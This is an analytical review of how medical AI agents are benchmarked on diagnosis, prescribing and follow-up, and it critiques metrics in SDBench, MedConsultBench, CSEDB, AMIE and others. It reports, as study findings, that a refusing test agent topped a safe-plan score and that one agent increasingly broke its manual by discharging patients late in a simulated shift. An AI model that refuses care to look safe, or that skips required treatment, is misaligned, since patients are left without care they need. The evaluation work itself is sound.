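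The new version also includes more typical emergency cases. Nori, Daswani and colleagues write on the project's website, *SDBench*, that these come from the anonymised hospital records in MIMIC, and that published results combine the validation and test cases. Developers normally use validation cases to adjust a system, so the combined score could slightly overstate performance. In the preprint, however, the team kept the 56 newest cases hidden until the design was final, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the others. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the high scores.

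### Why the physicians scored so low

The 21 physicians in the preprint scored 20% despite a median of 12 years' experience, but the test differed from their usual work. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, all working in the United States or Britain. The cases came from every branch of medicine, and many would normally go to a specialist. The journal also picks cases for their difficulty and teaching value. A generalist who suspects an unusual cancer and refers the patient has done the job properly, but gets no credit for the referral on SDBench.

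The physicians also worked without the help they would normally have. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, LLMs or other online sources, because the cases are on the internet and a search might turn up the answer. They could not consult colleagues, saw the cases only as text, and typed their requests into a chat window. They had instructions to finish as many cases as they could, and on average each completed 36 at 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours in total. The best physician got 41% right.

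For the *Science* paper, Microsoft measured the effect of banning references. Physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, EconoTimes reports, which cut MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to 47. On the emergency cases, physicians scored 47% and MAI-DxO 80%. The preprint's claim that the system was four times as accurate as doctors therefore depended heavily on the ban and the choice of cases. The ratio is about 2.3 with references and about 1.7 on emergency cases.

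A lead of 33 points is still large, and the doctors' lack of references can't explain all of it. But the comparison is with individual generalists. Telling whether MAI-DxO outperforms a hospital would require comparing it with a team of generalists and specialists on the same cases.

### Settling on a diagnosis too soon

Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence justifies it. An accuracy score detects premature closure only when the early diagnosis is wrong. An agent that decides on pneumonia from the woman's first sentence, orders nothing and happens to be right gets full marks for accuracy, and in SDBench its costs are also very low.

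MedConsultBench measures timing, but only whether the agent reaches a diagnosis too late. Qiao and colleagues find the first turn at which the agent has all the facts it needs for a diagnosis, then count how many turns pass before it gives that diagnosis a probability of at least 15%. An agent that names the diagnosis before it has the facts gets a delay of zero, the best possible result. The measure would need to count negative delays to detect premature diagnosis.

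Reading the transcripts is more informative. Nori and colleagues examined cases in which o3 on its own and o3 inside MAI-DxO gave different answers. One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. From the first round, MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital. It asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the diagnosis with a test for toxic alcohols, at a cost of $795. Nori and colleagues chose this example, though, and they don't count how often either system settled on a diagnosis too early.

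Among the models that Nori and colleagues ran without the panel, those that spent more were generally more accurate. Accuracy was 30–50% with little testing and 70–79% when models spent $4,000 or more per case. Weaker models generated fewer possible diagnoses and so never ordered the tests that would have revealed the right one. A low bill can therefore reflect premature closure as well as good judgement, so cost is hard to interpret without accuracy.

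Newer models may have the same weakness. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers an April 2026 study by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard, who found that leading LLMs were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at producing a differential. M3 Global Research, a research company, says the models settle on one diagnosis too early, when several are still possible. If so, scoring the final diagnosis would miss this weakness, because by that point there is often enough evidence to make the answer easy.

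### Marking the reasoning

Another approach is to score the agent's written explanation. For each diagnosis on the list, Qiao and colleagues have an LLM judge give 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four qualities: whether the explanation mentions the main findings, whether it uses findings that count against other diseases, whether the causes and timing make sense, and whether it expresses the right amount of doubt. The score is the average. Suppose an agent justifies pneumonia in the woman by citing her fever, the crackles and the X-ray, but ignores her lack of chest pain, gets the timing right and doesn't state its confidence. A judge might give 1, 0, 1 and 0.5, which averages 0.63. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.79 on this measure, GPT-5.1 0.75 and Qwen3-32B 0.65.

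Another measure covers negative findings. Clinicians note which absent symptoms matter for which diagnoses, and the score is the share of these pairs that the agent's explanation uses correctly. For example, the absence of chest pain makes an embolism somewhat less likely, and an agent that asks about chest pain gets no credit unless its explanation makes that connection.

MedR-Bench (*Nature Communications*, 2025) splits a model's reasoning into steps and compares them with published reports on 1,453 patients. Efficiency is the share of steps that add something new, factuality is the share of those steps that are medically correct, and completeness is the share of the report's reasoning that the model also covered. If a model writes six steps about the woman, one redundant and one false, and covers two of the four steps in the report, it scores 5/6 for efficiency, 4/5 for factuality and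 2/4 for completeness.

In MedR-Bench, from early 2025, models named the right diagnosis more than 85% of the time when they had all the relevant test results, and over 90% of their reasoning was factually correct. They often left out important steps, and they did worse when they had to choose the tests themselves. Completeness is the hardest score to interpret, since a model can reach a diagnosis by sound reasoning that differs from the case report's. A model's written explanation also may not describe how it reached its answer, so these scores are best read as measures of the explanation a doctor would have to check.

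### Ordering the wrong tests, or too many

Researchers can also judge test orders against clinical guidelines, as Hager, Jungmann and colleagues did in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (2024). They used 2,400 MIMIC patients who had one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. The models had to request examinations, blood tests and scans before diagnosing. The models did significantly worse than physicians, failed to follow guidelines on tests or treatment, and misread laboratory results. Changing the sequence in which they received information could change the diagnosis.

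Those were open models built on Llama 2, from 2023, and the study is now mainly of historical interest. On emergency cases from MIMIC, MAI-DxO beat physicians by 33 points, and MIRA has also done well on patients from that database. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. That model received the patients' histories instead of gathering them, so its result is little evidence of how well it chooses tests. The patients and the marking also differ between these studies, but results have clearly improved since 2024.

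LLMs may still order too many tests even though their accuracy has improved. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases the tests and referrals recommended by LLMs cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'. Microsoft found that MAI-DxO spends less than doctors, but MAI-DxO has a panel member whose job is to object to expensive tests. Without the panel, o3 spent 2.6 times as much as the physicians in SDBench, while GPT-4o spent slightly less than they did. Spending therefore depends on the model and on whether it has been told to consider cost.

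Agents also have computing costs. In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Liu and colleagues found that giving agents tools brought modest gains but greatly increased resource use. MAI-DxO's computing cost about 15 cents per case, which is trivial next to thousands of dollars of tests. Heavier computing use would matter more where an agent orders few tests or a patient is waiting for its reply.

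Price is also an incomplete measure of over-testing. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out risk, discomfort and delay, so a scan and an invasive biopsy with the same price count equally. A larger gap is that every patient in the journal cases is seriously ill. The main medical danger of unnecessary tests is a false positive in a healthy person, which leads to more tests and sometimes to treatment for a disease the person doesn't have. SDBench counts the price of a needless scan, but it can't measure how often an agent would tell a healthy person that they were sick.

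## How treatment plans are scored

Treatment is harder to score than diagnosis because two different plans can both be right for the same patient. Some researchers check each plan against rules that flag dangerous prescriptions, such as a drug the patient is allergic to. Others ask experts whether the plan is appropriate, precise enough to act on, and consistent with clinical guidelines. Rules are cheap to apply to thousands of plans, but they mostly detect harm. Experts can also judge whether a plan would make the patient better, but they cost more and often disagree.

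### Checking a prescription against rules

Qiao and colleagues use rules in MedConsultBench. They built a knowledge base from drug labels, guidelines and records of real prescriptions, and clinicians reviewed it. It lists contraindications (conditions that rule out a drug, such as pregnancy or severe kidney disease), acceptable doses, and pairs of drugs that interact dangerously. Marking a plan takes four steps:

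1. Software reads the agent's plan and picks out the drugs and doses.
2. A "safety critic" looks up the rules that apply to those drugs and to the patient's age, allergies, illnesses and current medicines.
3. The critic flags each rule that the plan breaks and rates how severe the violation is.
4. The plan fails if it has any "hard" violation, such as an absolute contraindication, a major interaction or a grossly wrong dose.

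The main text describes the critic as a fixed set of checks, but the appendix includes a prompt telling an LLM to act as a clinical pharmacist, so the verdicts probably depend partly on a model's judgement. The critic's chance-corrected agreement with clinicians was 0.82 on 200 examples, compared with 0.88 between two clinicians.

Three measures come out of this check:

> Safe-plan rate = plans with no hard violation / all plans

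> Interaction rate = dangerous pairs of drugs in the plan / all pairs of drugs in the plan

> Profile conflict rate = drugs in the plan that conflict with the patient's conditions / all drugs in the plan

Qiao and colleagues calculate the second and third for each patient and then average them.

| | Safe-plan rate (higher is better) | Interaction rate (lower) | Profile conflict rate (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
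| Doctors' baseline | 94.9% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 1.7% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 93% | 1.5% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 92% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 3.5% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 6.0% | 18% |

The best models produce safe plans almost as often as the doctors do. When the doctors' plans fail, the cause is probably a wrong dose, since they contain no dangerous drug pairs and almost no conflicts with the patient's profile. The doctors may have avoided dangerous pairs partly because the researchers used real prescribing patterns to help decide which interactions count as severe.

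### A dangerous prescription with a perfect score

Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses pneumonia in the 67-year-old woman with the cough but never asks about her medicines. It prescribes two common antibiotics, amoxicillin and clarithromycin. Clarithromycin strengthens the effect of warfarin by slowing its breakdown in the body.

The published interaction rate counts only pairs of drugs within the agent's own plan. The plan's two drugs make one harmless pair, so the rate is 0/1 = 0, a perfect score. If the formula included the warfarin the patient already takes, one of the three pairs would be dangerous and the rate would be 1/3. If the agent had prescribed clarithromycin alone, there would be no pairs to count, and the published rate would be zero whatever else she was taking.

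The safe-plan rate could reflect the mistake, because the critic's prompt includes the patient's current medicines and asks about interactions with them. If that information comes from the full case record, the critic would see the warfarin and fail the plan. If it comes only from the interview, the warfarin would be missing because the agent hadn't asked, and the plan would pass.

Another flaw in the interaction rate is that harmless drugs lower it. A plan with two drugs that interact dangerously has a rate of 1. Adding three harmless drugs raises the number of pairs from one to ten and lowers the rate to 0.1, although the patient is in no less danger. A more informative measure would be the share of patients exposed to at least one dangerous interaction, counting the medicines they already take.

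An agent can pass even a perfect rule check by luck. For example, an agent that never asked about the patient's medicines might still have chosen amoxicillin alone, and only the history-taking score would show that it hadn't asked.

### Why a safe plan can be useless

In the 50-case check comparing GPT-5.1 with three deliberately bad agents, the agent that refused to give any advice had the highest safe-plan rate, at 0.95. GPT-5.1 scored 0.91, the agent with a fixed list of questions scored 0.88, and the agent that gave random diagnoses and treatments scored 0.72.

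The gap between refusing and GPT-5.1 amounts to about two patients, so the exact figures matter little. The problem is the design, because a plan without drugs can't break a rule about drugs. In principle a refusal should score 1.00, but the critic may have marked some refusals down for leaving out standard treatment. Most drugs are safe for most patients, so a model's 94% should be compared with the random agent's score of about 72%, not with zero. Llama 3.1 8B's 68% on the full benchmark is below the random agent's score on the sample.

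The refusing agent would do badly on MedConsultBench as a whole, since it scored zero for both history-taking and diagnosis. But you can't identify it from its treatment scores, because all three treatment measures in the main ranking count errors and none gives credit for treating the disease. Qiao and colleagues define a quality score that combines safety with completeness, the share of the expected treatment that the plan includes, but they use it in the next stage, when the patient asks for a change to the plan.

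A completeness score would separate three plans for the woman using an invented checklist of four items: an effective antibiotic, a dose that suits her kidneys, an extra test of how fast her blood clots, and advice on when to come back.

| Plan | Hard violation | Published interaction rate | Interaction rate including warfarin | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to advise | No | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
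| Amoxicillin and clarithromycin at standard doses | Yes, if the critic knows about the warfarin | 0 | 0.33 | 1 of 4 |
| Amoxicillin at an adjusted dose, clotting test, advice on returning | No | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 |

A checklist has to allow for more than one right answer. If it named amoxicillin instead of "an effective antibiotic", an agent that chose an equally good drug would lose a mark.

### CSEDB's two scores

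*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB), which reports safety and effectiveness separately. The benchmark has 2,069 open-ended questions from 26 clinical departments, and 32 specialists revised the questions and wrote the marking standards. Of its 30 criteria, 17 concern safety, such as lethal drug interactions, dose errors and ignoring a severe allergy, and 13 concern effectiveness, such as following guidelines and planning follow-up.

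Several safety criteria require the model to act, for example by recognising life-threatening symptoms, assessing suicide risk, or including an essential high-risk medicine. A model that refused to answer should therefore fail them, so they are a better definition of safety than the absence of a bad prescription.

Some criteria are pass or fail. For others, a model earns points for each rule it satisfies. For example, a model that satisfies only the first of three rules worth 5, 4 and 3 points scores 5/12 = 0.42. Seven senior clinicians voted over three rounds on how much each criterion should count, from 1 for minor, reversible harm to 5 for immediate danger to life.

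> Total score = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

A model that misses a lethal interaction (weight 5) but plans follow-up perfectly (weight 2) would score 2/7 = 0.29 on those two questions. Eight of the 17 safety criteria are pass or fail according to the paper's text, but its list of criteria marks 15 that way.

The preprint, *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), gives each model's score on each criterion. These are the ones closest to prescribing, from tests in May and June 2025:

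| Model | Contraindicated drugs | Dose calculation | Lethal interactions | Following guidelines | Combining treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGPT (medical) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| o3 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
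| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The six models averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness, and scored 13.3% lower on high-risk questions than on ordinary ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-zero scores pull the averages down and are suspiciously low for a model of its generation. A fault in the run or the marking seems more likely than the model really missing 99% of lethal interactions. All six models are well over a year old, and current ones may do much better.

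Some of the dose errors may be arithmetic mistakes. Warner and colleagues found that their 61 models averaged about 44% on a set of medical calculations without a calculator, a tool an agent could easily have.

MedGPT beat the runner-up by 15.3 points overall, but this lead deserves caution because its developer, Medlinker, employs nine of the paper's authors. On the consensus questions of HealthBench, which OpenAI built, MedGPT scored 90.2% and DeepSeek-R1 89.3%. MedGPT may still be better at avoiding dangerous prescriptions, but the large gap appears on the test that its developer helped design. Language doesn't explain the gap, since MedGPT was still about 10% ahead after professional translators put 210 of the Chinese questions into English.

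The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored the answers, including its own, so Wang, Tang and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other models. The ranking barely changed, but individual scores differed by an average of about 0.23 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call this difference small, but it could be enough to make an unsafe-looking model seem acceptable.

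CSEDB also measures a model's worst answers, which matter for prescribing because a model that gives a lethal answer one time in ten is unsafe. The researchers asked each model 60 of the questions ten times and kept the lowest score for each question. MedGPT's score fell by about a third, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Qwen3-235B's fell by two-thirds. Scores fell less when the researchers made the models' answers less random.

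Each CSEDB question supplies all the facts in a single message, so it can't test whether a model would have asked about the warfarin.

### What experts can judge

Some questions about a plan, such as whether to treat now or wait, are hard to write as rules. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had specialist physicians rate the plans of AMIE, a Google research agent built on Gemini, and of 21 primary care physicians. Both the agent and the primary care physicians interviewed patient actors by text chat in 100 scenarios.

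Three specialists rated each plan without knowing who had written it. They judged whether the plan as a whole, its tests and its treatments were each appropriate, precise and in line with guidelines. They answered yes or no for most criteria and chose a point on a scale for the rest. A plan passed a criterion if the median rating was yes or one of the top two points on the scale.

A treatment plan is precise if somebody could carry it out as written. For example, it specifies an antibiotic's name, dose, route and duration and what to monitor, rather than just "prescribe an antibiotic". Specialists rated AMIE's plans at least as highly as the physicians' overall, and precision was one of its clearest advantages. At the first visit, 96% of AMIE's treatment recommendations were precise enough, compared with 62% of the physicians'.

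A precise plan is of little use if it is inappropriate. "Clarithromycin 500 mg by mouth twice a day for seven days" is precise, but it could make the woman bleed. Agreement with guidelines can mislead too, because a guideline for pneumonia may not fit a patient who also has kidney disease and takes warfarin. The scenarios came from the British guidelines that the specialists used as the standard. The physicians could consult those guidelines, but an agent that can search them in seconds has an advantage on this criterion.

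### Drug knowledge with the book open

A plan can also fail because the prescriber doesn't know the drug. Liévin and colleagues built RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, from official US and British drug references. Pharmacists checked the questions and rated their difficulty. AMIE and the physicians answered the questions both from memory ("closed book") and with reference texts ("open book").

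| | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions, closed book | 52.8% | 46.5% |
| Easier questions, open book | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| Harder questions, closed book | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| Harder questions, open book | 57.9% | 47.8% |

AMIE's lead was statistically significant only on the harder questions. Neither AMIE nor the physicians reached 75% in any condition, even though the physicians had the relevant drug label for each open-book question and AMIE could search the references. Missing information therefore can't explain most of the errors. Either the questions require difficult reasoning about the label, or some of them are unclear.

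Looking things up helped both gain about 21 points on the easier questions, but only six or seven on the harder ones. If a safety system only shows a prescriber the right page, many of the difficult mistakes will probably remain.

### Placing the order

In a hospital, a treatment plan takes effect only once someone enters it in the electronic health record. MedAgentBench tests whether an agent can do this in a simulated record system, using tasks based on clinical work. The system uses FHIR, the standard format hospital software uses to exchange data. The agent has to find the information it needs and place any orders.

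An agent can make the right clinical decision here and still fail because the system rejects its order. *Cura 1T* (2026), a paper on a healthcare model of the same name, reports that this was the model's main problem. The model often chose the right order but left out a required field, used a wrong code or sent details that didn't match the request.

Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the original best score of 69.7%, agents have come close to the maximum:

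| System | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | *Cura 1T* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | *Cura 1T* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | *Cura 1T* |
| Cura 1T, trained for this test | 97.3% | *Cura 1T* |

Much of the improvement came from better tools rather than better medical knowledge. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues rewrote the agent's instructions and gave it tools that format its requests correctly. With these changes, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, completed 91.0% of tasks. Adding a memory of its earlier failures raised this to 98.0%, though part of that gain may come from familiarity with the test. Cura 1T's gain from 84.7% to 97.3% is also partly artificial, because the developers trained it on imitations of the benchmark's orders and fixed an error in their test setup.

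MedAgentBench is therefore close to being unable to separate the best models, as MedQA already is. *PhysicianBench* (2026) sets harder tasks, taken from real consultations and placed in a record system with real patients' data. Scripts check whether the agent carried out each of 670 intermediate steps. The best of 12 agents completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, and no open-source model completed more than 19%.

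## How follow-up is scored

The 67-year-old woman with the cough now has a plan: an antibiotic at a dose that suits her kidneys, a clotting test, and advice on when to come back. Before she leaves, she might say that she can't travel to the clinic for the test. A week later, she might return still feverish. Researchers call both situations follow-up, but they require different skills. In the first, an agent has to change the plan without making it worse. In the second, it has to identify what has changed and use what it learned last time.

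Models do badly on most benchmarks of either kind. But AMIE, Google's research agent, did at least as well as physicians in a controlled comparison over three visits with each patient.

### When the patient objects to the plan

Qiao and colleagues use two main measures for the last stage of MedConsultBench, when the simulated patient questions the plan or objects to it. One is the share of replies that suit the patient's intent. Software identifies the intent, and an LLM judge decides whether the reply fits it. For example, a factual question should get a direct answer, and an anxious patient should be reassured. The judge considers the type of reply, so a wrong answer could pass. If the woman asked whether clarithromycin is safe with warfarin, "yes" would be wrong but would still be a direct answer.

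The other measure is the share of objections after which the agent produces an acceptable new plan:

> Success = the revised plan meets the new constraint, and Q(revised) ≥ τ × Q(original)

Q is the plan's quality score, which combines safety and completeness. The threshold τ is 0.9 when the case involves a core diagnosis (a common or dangerous one) and 0.8 otherwise.

Suppose pneumonia is a core diagnosis, the woman's first plan has a quality of 0.80, and she says the drug costs too much. The agent switches to a cheaper drug, and quality falls to 0.70. The new plan meets her constraint, but the agent fails because the plan needed a quality of at least 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. If the diagnosis were non-core, the minimum would be 0.64 and the agent would pass.

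The rule penalises an agent that gives the patient whatever she asks for when this makes her treatment worse. But it compares each agent with its own first plan, so a poor first plan makes the test easier. An agent that starts at 0.50 has a minimum of 0.45, so it can drop to 0.46 and pass, although its patient ends up with a much worse plan than the one that failed at 0.70. By the published formula, an agent that prescribes nothing before or after the objection would succeed with every patient who refuses injections. A fixed minimum quality would prevent both results.

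The rule also makes sense only when a good alternative exists. If a patient refuses the only effective drug, a good doctor may explain the danger and try to change her mind, but an agent that did so and kept the drug in the plan would fail.

| | Suitable replies | Successful revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' baseline | 84.0% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 71% | 46% |
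| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 18% |

The best models usually respond appropriately, but they fail to produce an acceptable new plan about half the time. Qiao and colleagues call follow-up the weakest stage for every model, though their own figures make this doubtful. Gemini 3 Pro reaches 60% of the doctors' score on revisions and only 13% of the doctors' information gain per turn in history-taking. The researchers also counted errors that a check of the diagnosis alone would miss. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 5.8% for failed revisions and 9.1% for history-taking errors.

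The 81.4% baseline comes from real online consultations, where doctors responded to their own patients' objections, while the models responded to a simulator's. The quality score also probably favours the doctors because it is based partly on real prescriptions, so the 32-point gap may overstate how far behind the models are.

One of the secondary measures of how the agent interacts with the patient checks whether it asks about her preferences, offers more than one reasonable option and explains the trade-offs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.70 on it and GPT-5.1 scored 0.66. The measure doesn't count towards the main ranking, although an agent that asked the woman about cost before prescribing might avoid her objection.

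### Several courses of treatment

In hospital, follow-up means reassessing the patient as test results arrive and treatment works or fails. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides 1,275 Chinese hospital records and 5,804 English case reports into courses, which are periods of the patient's stay with their own examination, tests, assessment and treatment. The Chinese records average 3.42 courses and the English reports 5.11. The agent chooses a hospital department, diagnoses and treats the patient in the first course, reassesses the patient and adjusts treatment in each later one, and gives a final diagnosis at discharge.

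The researchers score treatment by how much the agent's plan overlaps with the plan in the record. The overlap is the number of items in both plans divided by the number in either. Suppose the woman's record lists amoxicillin, oxygen and fluids, and an agent proposes amoxicillin, oxygen, a clotting test and rest. Two of the five distinct items match, so the overlap is 40%. The clotting test lowers the score, although it is a sensible precaution for someone on warfarin, and replacing amoxicillin with an equally good drug would lower it too.

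These are the treatment scores on the English cases:

| | First course | Later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Medical student, 100 cases | 83.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.2% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 12.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 5.7% |

Of the 21 models, 20 scored lower in later courses. In this version of the test, each model received the correct answers to all the previous steps, so its own earlier mistakes can't explain the drop. Hou and colleagues think the records get harder to use as they grow, because repeated tests and old treatments obscure the patient's current state. They sorted 200 errors by type, and one type was failing to notice a small but important change, such as a slight shift in a laboratory result.

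The student's scores are hard to believe. Doctors often choose different treatments for the same patient, so a student working independently would be unlikely to match 92% of what the hospital did. Perhaps the student wrote short plans in the style of the records while the models wrote long ones. Each model's drop in score is better evidence than its gap with the student, although later plans in the records may also be shorter, which would lower the overlap for a model that writes long plans. GPT-5-mini's assessments of the patient in later courses overlapped 60% with the record, so it often described the patient's condition correctly but proposed a different plan from the doctors'.

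Hou and colleagues removed patients who died and, from the English set, those who didn't improve. The recorded treatment is therefore a reasonable answer key, but agents are never tested on patients whose original treatment plan ultimately failed.

In *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to gather the facts itself by questioning four specialised agents at each stage of a real hospital admission before it commits to drugs, procedures and diagnoses. The best of seven models reached an F1 of only 0.31 on these decisions, and good decisions didn't reliably go with good information-gathering.

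A rubric can give credit for a sound plan that uses different words from the record. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports results on *NPC-RubricBench*, which has 17,688 criteria written for 405 cancer patients across six phases of care. Most models made sound decisions at the initial diagnosis. They made outright mistakes in staging, which establishes how far a cancer has spread, and at follow-up they often left out necessary actions and evidence. Their decisions improved when the request named the expected elements and got much worse when it was vaguer. Some of the omissions therefore came from the wording of the request, not from missing knowledge.

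### Finding and using an old record

Follow-up also requires reading the patient's history. *LongMedBench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 335 patients from the Boston database MIMIC-IV. The patients averaged 19.72 hospital stays with 44.91 recorded events in each, or nearly 900 events per patient. Few people are in hospital that often, so the test is unusually demanding.

The tasks cover finding facts, reasoning about time and making decisions. Models used explicit dates well but had trouble working out when something happened from indirect clues. For example, an entry saying that the woman started warfarin after her clot is harder to use than one giving the start date, because the model has to find the date of the clot.

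Search tools and memory systems helped the models find facts, but the models' decisions still depended heavily on the text in their immediate context. When asked, an agent might therefore correctly report that the woman takes warfarin, but then prescribe clarithromycin at a later visit because the warfarin entry isn't in its context.

*ObGynLongBench* (2026) found a similar problem in pregnancy records from one hospital. Models answered multiple-choice questions well when they received the relevant evidence directly, but did worse when they had to find it in the record of one visit or in the whole history. Agents that searched the record did best. Errors at different decision points also tended to occur in the same patients.

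### An emergency shift under time pressure

Emergency doctors have to follow up many patients at once. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asclepius*, tested agents in the Clinical Environment Simulator, which simulates a six-hour emergency shift with one physician, six nurses and four beds. Twelve patients arrive at different times. Their vital signs keep changing, test results take time to come back, and a patient can get worse while the agent attends to someone else.

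An LLM judge scores each patient's care from 1 to 5 on diagnosis, critical actions (the urgent steps the patient needed), timeliness and disposition (the decision to admit the patient or send them home). These are average scores over ten shifts, or 120 patients, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model:

| | Diagnosis | Critical actions | Timeliness | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 4.22 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.53 |
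| With clinical tools and a written manual | 4.39 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 4.52 |
| Asclepius | 4.38 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 4.54 |

A test of diagnosis alone would show almost no faults in these agents. For example, one patient had atrial flutter, a fast and abnormal heart rhythm. The agent with tools and a manual diagnosed it correctly and ordered a blood thinner and fluids, but nothing to slow the heart. The patient's heart rate rose from 135 to 153 and blood oxygen fell from 95% to 86%. Asclepius added a drug to control heart rate and a longer-term blood thinner, and the patient improved.

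The agent's work also got worse as the shift went on. Yuan and colleagues counted how often it admitted or discharged patients after ordering at most one treatment, which the manual forbids. The rate rose from 16% in the first two hours to 57% in the last two. Asclepius saw the same patients in the same order, and its rate rose only from 10% to 12%, so harder patients late in the shift can't explain the whole increase.

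Asclepius adds a library of treatment regimens, separate subagents for choosing the next patient, diagnosing and completing treatment, and a manual that another agent rewrites after studying earlier shifts. On the four shifts that the rewriting agent had never seen, the gain in critical actions was a statistically significant 0.63 points, but the gain in timeliness was not significant. Each system worked each shift only once. Scores from four other LLM judges showed similar gains, but no clinicians checked the scores. The comparison includes only AI agents, so it doesn't show whether a score of 2.94 is poor by a physician's standards.

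Yuan and colleagues also report, less convincingly, that Asclepius cut the gap in timeliness between severe and other patients from 1.13 points to 0.23. They classed patients as severe if the judge had given the baseline agent's care a low overall rating. The baseline was therefore almost certain to look slow with those 20 patients, and a different system would probably look better with them even if it were no better overall.

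### AMIE over three visits

Liévin and colleagues also tested care over time when they compared AMIE with primary care physicians. Each of the 100 scenarios had three visits, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment at the later visits. The scenarios covered five areas of medicine, including heart disease and neurology. In some, the patient didn't tell the whole truth or had several illnesses whose treatments conflicted.

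The same patient actor played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. The 21 physicians worked in Canada and India and had a median of nine years' experience after training. After every visit, AMIE and the physician each wrote a differential diagnosis and a plan, which the three specialists rated blind.

AMIE has two agents. One talks to the patient and keeps a summary that carries over between visits. The other searches 627 guideline documents, reads about six of them at once, drafts four plans and merges them into one. The physicians had access to the same documents and could read them for as long as they liked after each chat.

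The table gives the share of scenarios in which the specialists' median rating was favourable:

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate: AMIE | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Overall plan appropriate: physicians | 72% | 80% | 81% |
| Treatments appropriate: AMIE | 87% | 90% | 94% |
| Treatments appropriate: physicians | 66% | 62% | 71% |
| Treatments precise: AMIE | 96% | 95% | 95% |
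| Treatments precise: physicians | 62% | 65% | 67% |
| Tests precise: AMIE | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Tests precise: physicians | 87% | 82% | 82% |

All these differences are statistically significant. The physicians scored slightly higher on a few other criteria, such as avoiding unnecessary tests at the third visit (90% against 88%), but none of those differences was significant. The gap in overall appropriateness narrowed from 23 points to 17, although Liévin and colleagues write that it closed at later visits. The gap in appropriate treatments didn't narrow at all.

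AMIE and the physicians nearly always gave appropriate advice about follow-up itself. At the second visit, AMIE did so in 100% of scenarios and the physicians in 97%. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, but a gap of three scenarios in 100 is too small to produce that value, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

The specialists also rated ten aspects of managing a patient on a five-point scale, such as weighing the patient's preferences and adjusting the plan over time. The actors rated seven of them. Across the 51 combinations of aspect, visit and type of rater, the median share of scenarios was 49% for ties, 47% for AMIE doing better and 7% for the physicians doing better. These medians were calculated separately, so they don't add up to 100%. Ties include scenarios with a missing rating, and on a five-point scale two conversations of different quality can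 easily get the same mark. The ties are therefore weak evidence that AMIE and the physicians were equally good, but they do mean that AMIE had no visible advantage in about half the comparisons. In the actors' ratings of monitoring and adjusting the plan, ties became less common at later visits, which a test with one visit would not have shown.

Text chat suits a chatbot better than a physician, who normally hears the patient's voice and often sees their face. Liévin and colleagues chose it partly because voice or video would have made it much harder to hide whether AMIE or a physician was replying. Typing may also explain part of the gap in precision. AMIE generates a detailed plan in seconds, while a physician who types "antibiotic" may know the right dose but not write it down. In a hospital, the ordering system would prompt for the dose and often fill in a standard one.

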